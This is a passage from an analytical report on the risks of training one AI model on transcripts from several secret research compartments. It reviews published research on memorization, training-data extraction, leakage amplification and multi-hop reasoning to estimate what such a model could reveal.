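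A merged model also conflicts with ISL4's limit on shared systems, which is meant to stop one break-in from exposing several compartments, because the model is a shared service built from the compartments' contents. If ISL4's file tags worked as intended through a training run, the weights file would be tagged with all ten compartments, and the system would block anyone from copying it to an unapproved server without a logged exemption. The tags would in effect apply the union rule in software. Under ISL5's one-compartment rule for staff, even a model trained on two of the most sensitive compartments would have no eligible users.

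### The Pentagon's plan

A plan inside the US Defense Department is the nearest public parallel. *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* (O'Donnell, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review in March, first reported that officials were discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified material. Models were already being used to answer questions about classified documents but had not been trained on them. A defense official cited in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* said training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

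These safeguards are about keeping secrets inside the department. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that staff could get information above their clearance if the whole department used one model, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. He did not expect the information to reach the public, since the models would be for military use only.

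This is the ten-compartment case in a much larger organization that is better prepared for it than an AI company. The department already has legally defined classification levels, and a person whose job is to summarize classified documents must carry their markings over to the summary. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget describes an equivalent rule for models. The Pentagon planned to run a trial on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. According to the official, the trial would measure how well the models performed. It could show whether training was worthwhile, but it couldn't show whether staff would see secrets they shouldn't, because the data would contain none. The reports describe a plan under discussion, so they are evidence that informed people take the problem seriously, not that any such model has leaked.

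### The case for merging anyway

A lab that wanted to merge its compartments could reasonably argue that weights are easier to guard than scattered insights. The second level of RAND's separate framework for weights already keeps them on servers and off laptops. If researchers asked a well-guarded model for help instead of sending each other documents, there might be fewer stray copies.

That works against someone trying to copy the weights, but the model's answers have to leave the servers for anyone to use it. Merging also raises the standard of protection the weights need. RAND accepts that a company might guard its weights more strictly than its insights, or the reverse, depending on which it values more. Once the weights contain the insights, the weights need at least as much protection as the most sensitive compartment.

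Many insights also expire. RAND notes that some give an advantage for only a few weeks, because the field moves on or someone else has the same idea. By the time a lab has collected a season's transcripts, trained on them and released the model, some of the insights in them may already be in published papers. Others stay valuable for years, and a merged model holds both kinds. Under Executive Order 13526, a document that draws on several classified sources stays classified for as long as the source with the longest classification period, and its writer must list all the sources. If the same rule applied to models, one durable secret from ALPINE would keep the whole model restricted long after the other nine compartments' secrets had lost their value.

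I expect researchers to object that people already carry secrets between compartments. An engineer who spends two years in ALPINE and then moves to SUMMIT still remembers the recipe, and no lab could function if it tried to make her forget it. RAND agrees that this is a risk. It lists former employees as a way for insights to escape, partly because they may not realize which parts of their knowledge are proprietary, and at ISL5 it calls for a cooling-off period for some moves between compartments. But a merged model exposes ten compartments' secrets to 90 people on the day of its release, while the engineer takes one compartment's secrets to one new team. She has also signed an agreement about those secrets and can recognize a question she shouldn't answer.

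Merging can still be reasonable for some labs. A model that has learned from every team could be very valuable, though nobody has published a measurement of the gain. A company loses little by merging if it is willing to clear all its researchers for everything. If it isn't, the merged model still gives those researchers much of that access.

It also gives it to anyone who gets hold of one researcher's login. The experts RAND consulted rated exposed passwords and social engineering as feasible for every class of attacker, down to amateurs with a budget of $1,000. Suppose that each of the 90 logins has a 1 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, independently of the others. With compartments intact, the chance that an attacker gets a login that reaches ALPINE is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 percent. With the merged model it is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent. Before the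 merger, an attacker needed at least five logins to cover all ten compartments, and now one will do. (How much of each secret the attacker could extract depends on what the weights retain.)

The lab would also be less likely to notice an intruder. At ISL3, an intruder who collects material from one compartment after another makes a series of unusual requests, which the monitoring system is designed to catch. An intruder with Dr. Chen's password could ask the merged model about all ten compartments in an afternoon, and the log would show only a SUMMIT researcher using the company's research assistant.

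## What the weights retain from transcripts

An intruder who logs in as Dr. Chen can get only what the merged model's weights retain from training. The weights could retain a research secret as an exact number, as the substance of a finding, or as better judgment about which experiments are worth running. Researchers have good methods for measuring retention of exact numbers, rough methods for findings, and almost none for judgment.

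### From exact digits to research judgment

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word or digit for digit. A model would have to memorize ALPINE's peak learning rate, 0.00031, this way, because dropping a zero could ruin a training run.

A model can also retain a fact without its wording. It could warn Dr. Chen that too much code makes training unstable, using a sentence that no ALPINE agent wrote, so a search for matching text would find nothing.

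Acquired skill is harder to trace to any one transcript. After training on thousands of ALPINE's experiments, a model might pick the better of two data mixes more often. Developers have tried to teach this skill directly, using past research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does much the same with far smaller models, which have 8 billion weights. The skill saves computing power because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, as *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental judgment, points out.

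ALPINE could lose much of its lead this way without anyone being able to name the secret that leaked. To measure the loss, the lab would have to train a second model without ALPINE's transcripts and compare the two models' predictions about new experiments. That would be expensive, and most research on retention deals with exact text instead.

### Measuring memorization by rank

A tester could simply ask the model for a secret, but a wrong answer would not reveal whether the weights had retained nothing or almost everything. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a finer test. The tester plants a canary in the training data, which is a unique false detail such as "The random number is 281265017." After training, the tester looks up the probability that the model gives to the canary and to every other number that could have stood in its place, and ranks them from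 most to least likely. The canary's exposure is then:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

For example, ALPINE's security team might plant a false six-digit run number, which has a million possible values. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. At that rank, the number would probably never appear in an ordinary answer, but someone trying numbers in the order the model ranks them would reach it after 1,000 tries instead of about 500,000. If the model had retained nothing, the number could rank anywhere, and its typical exposure would be 1 bit.

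High exposure doesn't mean that a secret will come out in conversation. In one of the paper's experiments the canary ranked first among a billion alternatives, yet the model's likeliest first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. The maximum also depends on the number of alternatives. A learning rate with two significant digits, somewhere in a range of five powers of ten, has 450 possible values, so its exposure can't exceed 8.8 bits. A secret that small is easy to guess and takes up very little room in the weights. For a finding about data mixes, nobody can list all the alternatives, so exposure suits hyperparameters better than it suits most of what ALPINE knows. (Labs can also use canaries to check whether they have removed a secret from a model.)

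Carlini and colleagues got very different results from two models. They repeatedly trained a tiny model, with about 600,000 parameters, on 5 megabytes of financial news and one added sentence containing a made-up social security number. The model could complete the number from its first few digits. For Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails, they planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10 bits.

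### Size, repetition and timing

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) linked memorization to model size, the number of times a passage appeared in training and prompt length. Those patterns have largely held up, but later experiments have added conditions that matter for a lab training on its transcripts.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included certain inserted text, such as book passages and biographies, repeated up to 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that appeared once was more likely to survive in the smaller training set. Models could also forget inserted text that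 stopped appearing during training. The team therefore advises developers to dilute sensitive data in a large training set and place it early.

If a lab fine-tuned its successor model on transcripts, the secrets would come late in training and in a small dataset. With monthly updates, the newest secrets would always come last.

The effect of appearing late in training depends on the size of the training steps. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the company's GPT-OSS-20B model to sort questions from bank customers. They added invented customers with random four-digit codes. Each code appeared eight times, and its maximum possible exposure was 13.29 bits. With a constant step size, median exposure rose from 3.68 bits for codes in the first fifth of training to the maximum for codes in the last fifth. When the steps shrank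 toward the end of training, as they often do in practice, exposure fell from 8.76 bits for the early codes to 1.32 for the late ones.

Other secrets in the training data also affected how much the model retained. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every planted code appeared four times. When the training run also included codes that appeared more often, the median exposure of the four-time codes reached the maximum. If real secrets behave like this, a lab that adds SUMMIT's transcripts to ALPINE's could increase what the model retains from ALPINE. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the planted codes all had the same format and ALPINE's secrets don't look much like SUMMIT's. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the cause of the effect open.

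In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested recall in three models of different sizes. They used 200 email addresses of employees at Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, after removing any that could be guessed from the person's name. With several tries at each address, a model with 8 billion parameters recalled 0.5 percent of them, one with 397 billion recalled 5 percent, and one with 671 billion recalled 15.5 percent. The models also differ in design and training data, so size may not explain the whole gap. But a lab would probably want its successor model to be as large as it could afford.

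Transcripts may repeat a secret far more often than the people involved realize. A file that an agent opens early in a 300-step session can reappear in hundreds of training samples. Research systems that list their best configurations at the start of every cycle repeat the most successful settings most often, which are the ones a rival would most want.

### Copying a number and recalling it

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found a reason why much of this repetition may do little harm. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on what the agent wrote. The files and messages the agent read serve as input, so the model is not directly trained to produce them.

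In one version of the bank experiment, the customer's code appeared in both the input and the answer during training. Even after 64 appearances per code, median exposure was below 1.2 bits when the testers hid the code. The model had learned to copy whatever code it saw, and when the testers substituted a different one, it copied that one every time. In another version, the training input had the code blacked out, so the model could produce it only from memory, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

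When an ALPINE agent reads the learning rate 0.00031 in schedule_v7.py and types it into the command for run 212, it is copying the value. Training on that command would mostly teach the successor model to take learning rates from schedule files, which is harmless. The researcher's correction is also somewhat protected from being retained in the weights, since it is part of the input and the agent's next action follows it.

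Ordinary engineering choices can remove this protection. Some labs may compute the penalty on the whole transcript, so the model has to predict the file's contents with nothing earlier to copy from. Training software may also split a long session, leaving the file in one piece and the command in another. MiniMax's prompt distillation deliberately creates the blacked-out condition by deleting instructions from the training copy. If ALPINE's standing instructions specified the learning rate, this method would be very effective at training it into the weights.

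Findings may be more at risk than copied numbers. When Schwarzschild and colleagues disguised the codes in the input, for example by replacing digits with the names of fruit, exposure was generally between the results for visible and blacked-out codes. The input still contained all the information, but the model had to decode it. An agent's remark that training becomes unstable above one-third code is somewhat similar, because it follows from results earlier in the session but isn't a copy of them. If the comparison holds, the model is more likely to retain what ALPINE's agents worked out than what they looked up. The comparison is loose, however, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that abstract facts may not behave like random codes.

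### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how many bits a model can store. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the data grew, the stored total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models stored individual details until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many texts shared.

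We can use this figure to put a rough upper bound on what an adapter with 100 million parameters could hold:

100,000,000 parameters × 3.6 bits = 360,000,000 bits = 45 megabytes

Adapters may hold somewhat less than this. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, which would give 25 to 42.5 megabytes for our adapter. The figure also depends on the kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained to memorize random labels, or 10 megabytes for our adapter. All of these experiments used models much smaller than a leading lab's.

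Even the lowest estimate leaves plenty of room for a recipe. If ALPINE's recipe had 30 settings, and each took 8.8 bits, as a learning rate does, it would take up 264 bits, or 33 bytes. An adapter that held 10 megabytes could store it about 300,000 times.

*LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab about when adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning, estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token. A whole transcript of 100,000 tokens would then contain about 100,000 bits, and a 45-megabyte adapter could store at most 3,600 such transcripts. A busy research organization might produce that many transcripts in a few days. The adapter could never hold the entire pool, but it would still have room for ALPINE's recipe, and whether it learns the recipe depends on how the lab trains it.

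### Imitating a session and practicing a task

In supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn from every token the agent wrote. In policy gradient, the most common kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete attempt and gets one score at the end. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this score provides only about one bit of information, however long the attempt is. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of roughly 10,000 math problems. At one bit per attempt, it could have absorbed at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, from its rewards.

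That is still more than a thousand times the size of our 33-byte recipe. But a reward can strengthen only what the model has already produced, and if no attempt earns a reward, the model learns nothing. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the one-bit estimate may not apply to other methods. For example, a method that trained the model to predict the results of its commands could extract much more information from each attempt.

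Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a small model, using the same adapter and three passes through the data for each. They planted random numbers that appeared only in the answers. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

| Planted secret | Copies in the training data | Bits retained after supervised fine-tuning | Bits retained after GRPO |
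|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two-digit code | 16 or 64 | nearly all | 0 |
| Eight-digit number (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

GRPO failed because the model almost never guessed the secrets. It made 1,536 attempts at each two-digit code that had 64 copies, and at most ten were right. It never guessed an eight-digit number correctly. On three-digit addition, where the model already gave the correct answer most of the time, GRPO stored a total of about 57 bits of information specific to its training examples, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning.

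Reinforcement learning exercises built from ALPINE's transcripts could teach a model ALPINE's insights even if the model never imitates the sessions themselves. In the exercise based on run 212, a capable model would probably try switching to the second data mix earlier in at least a few attempts, and it would then learn from the reward which of its guesses was correct. The exercises probably wouldn't reveal a password or a codeword, because a model is unlikely to guess one.

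The wording of an exercise can also leave traces in the weights. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. This surprised them because such training rewards good answers, not reproduction of the questions. For reasons they don't know, it had made many of the questions more probable, in some cases from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Their technique doesn't immediately work on closed models, whose users have less control over the input. However, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that audits can already detect traces of individual problems in models trained this way.

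A lab that uses transcripts only to build tasks keeps the agents' reasoning and most exact numbers out of the training targets. It may still expose anything it writes in the instructions and any solution the reward confirms. For example, if the instructions for ALPINE's exercise said that the run fails when code exceeds a third of the data, the model would read that finding at the start of every attempt.

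Barbero and colleagues also studied supervised fine-tuning, using the open model OLMo 2. They compared the model's output with its training data by matching text and by using a second model to judge similarity of meaning. By a conservative estimate, text matching missed at least nine-tenths of what they recovered. In one case the model reproduced a math problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong answer choices, so the standard test did not count it as memorized. A lab that searched only for exact text could therefore badly underestimate a leak.

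In the paper, the model was much more likely to retain examples if it had seen similar ones earlier in training. This finding is more reassuring, because an original insight resembles little public material and so might be harder to retain.

### When nobody can extract the secret

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings varied between models, so these figures don't rank them. Across all the books they tried, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less of the text.

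These results show that weights can store a very long text and that a commercial product's safeguards don't always prevent the model from reproducing it. They are weak evidence about whether a model would retain a learning rate from one log file, because a famous novel probably appears in training data many times, both in full and in quotations.

Most of the evidence suggests that details appearing only once in the training data are hard to recover from the weights. Smart Compose had negligible exposure for its rarest canaries. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning retained 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the data. That narrows about 90 million possibilities to the equivalent of 4 million, which would be little help to a thief. Nobody would be likely to recover the number 0.00031 if it appeared once in a large and varied training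 set.

A failed extraction doesn't prove that the secret is absent. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that other questions might have drawn out codes that theirs did not. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could extract nothing from a model but could still tell whether a given text had been in its training data, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A rival who already suspected ALPINE's rule about code might need only that kind of confirmation. Morris and colleagues predict that such tests will fail on typical training text for today's large models, which train on far more data than they can store. The tests might work better on a fine-tuning set of transcripts, which would be much smaller.

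Later training can also make a model reveal memorized secrets that it couldn't recall before. Zhang and Mireshghallah measured how many Enron email addresses three models could recall, then gave the models reinforcement learning on about a thousand factual questions, none of which contained an email address. Recall in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 15.5 percent of the addresses to 37 percent. The models never produced any of the invented addresses that the researchers also asked for, so the increase wasn't due to lucky guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests exactly as often as before, so a safety check that measured only refusals would have missed the change.

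*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning led three leading models to reproduce text from books word for word, which they had previously refused to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that even reinforcement learning with incorrect rewards made some Qwen models better at retrieving test questions they had memorized. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the questions, did not improve.

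A lab might question its successor model thoroughly in January, find no trace of ALPINE, and give SUMMIT access to it. If the lab then trained the model further in February, even on data unrelated to ALPINE, the January result would no longer be reliable. The lab would have to repeat its tests after every update for as long as ALPINE's secrets were worth protecting.

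## How a model combines facts from separate compartments

A model trained on ten compartments might store all their secrets (co-storage), and it might also work out something that none of the compartments states (inference). Co-storage depends only on what the weights retain, while inference also requires the model to connect the retained facts. Models are often much worse at connecting facts than at remembering them, at least when they have to answer immediately.

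Suppose that, after Dr. Chen receives her summary, ALPINE's agents discover that the recipe saves computing power only if the training data contains plenty of worked engineering solutions, in which engineers have written out every step. SUMMIT's transcripts record that the company is buying a large collection of these solutions, for delivery in March. Neither compartment has a document that specifies what the next big training run will use, but someone with both facts could conclude that it will use ALPINE's recipe and start after the delivery.

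The conclusion isn't certain, because the company could want the data for something else. Say that people in ALPINE see a 20 percent chance that the next run will use their recipe. If managers have chosen the recipe, there is a 90 percent chance that they are buying engineering solutions. If they haven't, there is still a 15 percent chance. Learning about the purchase then raises the 20 percent to:

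(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.60, or 60 percent

Anyone who can get both facts out of the model can do this arithmetic without its help, so co-storage is enough for an intruder who knows what to look for. The model's own inferences matter more for people who don't. Dr. Chen might ask which dataset to clean first, and the model might advise her to finish the engineering solutions by March because the next run's efficiency depends on them. Inference also matters to a lab that searches its transcripts for secrets, since no transcript contains this one. (Classification by compilation would protect the combination, but only after someone had noticed it.)

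### Acting on facts from training

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that are not in the prompt. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023) with seven invented chatbots. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, such as that Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the model a question in English, as if it were Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German.

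After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model passed at most 6 percent of the tests. It had passed 2 percent before training, and the team attributed the difference to noise. After training on 300 differently worded versions of each description, it passed 17 percent. This is a problem for a lab, because agents that discuss a finding in many sessions will word it in many ways.

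A harder version of the test has the same structure as our example. Some documents said that an invented company, Latent, had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, so the model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, passed 9 percent of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They trained a smaller LLaMA model to write film reviews, rewarding each review with up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for being in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 steps, a model that had already trained on Pangolin's description was writing 88 percent of its reviews in German. A control model trained without that description never learned to earn the bonus.

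A fact from earlier training had led the model to try something that the reward could then strengthen. Similarly, a model that had learned about ALPINE's recipe might try it in an exercise built from SUMMIT's work, and the reward would show that it works there.

### Evidence scattered across many documents

In our example, two sentences are enough to reveal the secret, but other secrets are spread across many more. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five real cities meaningless names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its approximate distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. That leaves a huge ring of possible places, but the rings around many known cities cross at Paris.

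When the researchers asked which city the name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use the answer without stating it. Asked to choose a food commonly eaten in the unknown city, it gave the correct option a 57 percent probability, even though the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked much worse than training on them, though the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing about those examples. They concluded that the model had probably identified the cities during training. If so, a lab that reads a model's written reasoning might never see the inference.

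In another of the paper's five tasks, GPT-3.5 trained on inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions, each named with six random letters, and then had to write down each function's definition. It recovered most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. ALPINE's sessions, with their different data mixes and switching times, pose a similar problem. There are only forty of them, while GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 relevant examples for each question, but each session contains far more information than a pair of numbers.

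Most of these tasks gave the hidden fact a label, such as City 50337, that the model could link to what it learned. Without labels, GPT-3.5 did better than chance but still poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Later experiments extended this to models' own habits. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to make risky choices could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another case, in which models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure. A successor model that had only seen ALPINE's agents switch data mixes early might therefore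 be able to state the rule they were following.

A model may also be able to combine two halves of a secret that it learns at different times. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to draw inferences about later examples. In a lab that updates its model monthly, January's transcripts could help the model interpret February's.

### Why two new facts often stay apart

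*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) provides the most direct evidence against a cross-compartment inference. A two-hop question takes two facts to answer. The researchers invented 693 sets of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They put the two facts in separate documents, worded each in 30 ways, and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn how to join facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243.

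The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born without writing anything first. Most did well when they could reason in writing. Once a model has written the spouse's name, Hay, it only has to recall where Hay was born.

Putting both facts in the same training document helped the models answer silently. So did using a fact that the model already knew from its original training. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered correctly about 20 percent of the time.

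*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where two-hop reasoning fails inside a small language model, which processes its input through eight layers in sequence. By the fifth layer, the model had usually identified the middle item, which would be Hay in the example above. The upper layers then had to look up a fact about Hay. But when the model was learning single facts, the lower layers had always done the lookup, and the upper layers had only learned to turn a finished answer into output. The model could answer a two-hop question only if the question's second fact had already served as the second step of some question in training.

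The team largely fixed the problem by passing the model's result through the same layers a second time, a design called looping. Looping may not be enough when a model trains to predict every token, as language models usually do, rather than only the answers to questions. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard model and two looped ones trained this way answered almost no two-hop questions whose middle item had never appeared in a two-hop example. A new looped design did better for a while, but its accuracy fell as training continued.

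*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), by Karmim, Martí and colleagues, may contain the most relevant result for a lab with compartments. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For these people, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76 percent. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, it stayed at 1 or 2 percent under every condition, even when the model could recall 97 percent of the single facts.

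Compartmented secrets are like those separate biographies. ALPINE's staff never discuss the company's purchases and SUMMIT's staff never discuss the recipe, so the training data contains no text that combines the two. This separation would give the lab some protection even after it had pooled the transcripts. The protection is weak, though, because it applies to models that answer without reasoning, and the largest model in the experiment had only 774 million parameters.

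### Larger models and written reasoning

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this ability appears late. Its two-hop test gives the model seven short sentences about people's birth years in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. Guessing would score 33 percent. Nearly every model with up to 8 billion parameters stayed within 5 points of that, and only the largest models of the standard design reached about 50 percent.

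Much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately.

| Model | Two-hop questions right | Three-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
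| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent, although the numbers contain no information about the answer. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may still have done some hidden reasoning.

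These models learned the facts in their original training, so the scores may overstate how well they would combine two secrets learned from transcripts. But the scores show that the ability to combine facts silently can grow a great deal between model generations, so a lab shouldn't assume that its next model will fail where GPT-4o did.

A model used as a research assistant will usually be allowed to reason in writing. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested combining facts this way with real text in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They mention companies that train models on internal documents as one setting where it matters. They trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, then taught them to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering questions that drew on several. When each article was a separate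 training example, the models answered 57 to 70 percent of the questions correctly. Models that skipped the written recall did worse. The models had probably seen some of the articles before, which would have made the task easier.

Written reasoning depends on the model recalling its starting facts correctly. Llama 3.1 8B often named the right article but got its contents wrong, in 44 percent of cases on one set of questions and 51 percent on the other. A model that misremembered ALPINE's condition as a need for chemistry papers would reach a false conclusion about the next run.

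Training software often packs several documents into one sequence to save computing power. In the same experiments, packing related articles together and letting the model connect them raised one model's score from 62 to 79 percent. An engineer could choose this setting for efficiency and unintentionally make it easier for the model to combine ALPINE's secrets with SUMMIT's. However, the experiment packed together articles chosen for the same question, and random packing would rarely put the two crucial transcripts in the same sequence.

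Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a weaker result in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using news entirely new to their models. They trained adapters for three 7-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, then asked multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer immediately. Training on the raw text raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points, to 32 to 39 percent. Giving the models the relevant passages in the prompt raised it to 65 to 75 percent. Each question came from a single short passage, so the facts were much closer together than two compartments' secrets would be.

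Training on other questions about the same events worked best, with 81 to 88 percent of answers correct. Some of that gain may have come from learning the question format. Even so, a lab that turns its transcripts into questions and answers should expect its model to make more use of them than a model trained on the plain logs would.

### Three ways to train on ALPINE and SUMMIT

This table compares what different models would do if someone asked about the company's next big training run. The answers are inferences from the experiments above.

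| Model | What it learned | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for ALPINE | The recipe needs engineering solutions | The company may buy some, but the model can't confirm it or give a date |
| Separate model for SUMMIT | Engineering solutions arrive in March | The run will probably use the new data, with no mention of the recipe |
| Joint model, answering at once | Both facts | Often little better than the separate models, if both facts are new |
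| Joint model, reasoning in writing | Both facts | The run will probably use the recipe and start after March, if the model recalls both facts correctly |

Dr. Chen is likely to give the joint model an easier task than any of these. She works in SUMMIT, so her prompt will often include SUMMIT's files, perhaps with the delivery date. The model then has to recall only one fact, the recipe's need for engineering solutions, and can read the other. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers some indirect support. Models with documents stored only in extra weights struggled with multi-step questions, but the stored knowledge helped when the prompt contained the text as well. (The weights and the prompt held the same documents in that experiment, whereas here they would hold different ones.)

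The joint model could answer correctly without combining the two compartments. The SUMMIT model can guess half of the secret, since companies generally train on the data they buy. The ALPINE model might work out all of it if a newspaper had reported the purchase. It would then have one new fact and one familiar one, and Llama 3 8B could silently join such a pair about 20 percent of the time. Even small models can beat chance on news they have never seen. Before any training on the events of 2024, the models that Yang and colleagues used scored 28 to 33 percent on questions where blind guessing would score 25 percent.

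To measure inference, a lab would need four models: one trained on neither compartment, one on each, and one on both. It would ask each model the same questions several times. Only questions that the joint model answers reliably and the other three don't would be evidence of inference, because a joint model that merely stores both compartments should be able to answer any question that either separate model can. Training four models would be expensive, but the lab would also learn which secrets separate models would fail to protect because an outsider with access to only one compartment could guess them.

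### From invented facts to research transcripts

Real transcripts would make some of these inferences harder. In the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, both facts used the same name, Hay, but two compartments may use different names for the same thing. ALPINE's agents might write about "mix C" while SUMMIT's agents use the supplier's name for the same data, and the model would have to match the two names before it could connect the facts. The crucial fact might also appear only once, among thousands of sessions about something else.

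Transcripts also contain mistakes. An agent may write that the recipe needs chemistry papers and correct itself two days later. Such contradictions don't necessarily prevent learning. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on conflicting claims from two invented news sources about what various chatbots did. When other training data agreed with one source three-quarters of the time, the model's answers matched that source in 92 percent of new cases. A model might similarly learn to give researchers' corrections more weight than agents' first guesses.

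In other ways, transcripts could make inference easier than it was in the experiments. Agents repeat important findings in different words, and the models in the chatbot experiment needed that kind of repetition. Some secrets build on public research that is already in the model's training data. Compartments are also rarely sealed perfectly. An agent that schedules computing time for the whole company might see both ALPINE's request for March and SUMMIT's delivery date, and its transcript would put the two facts in one document.

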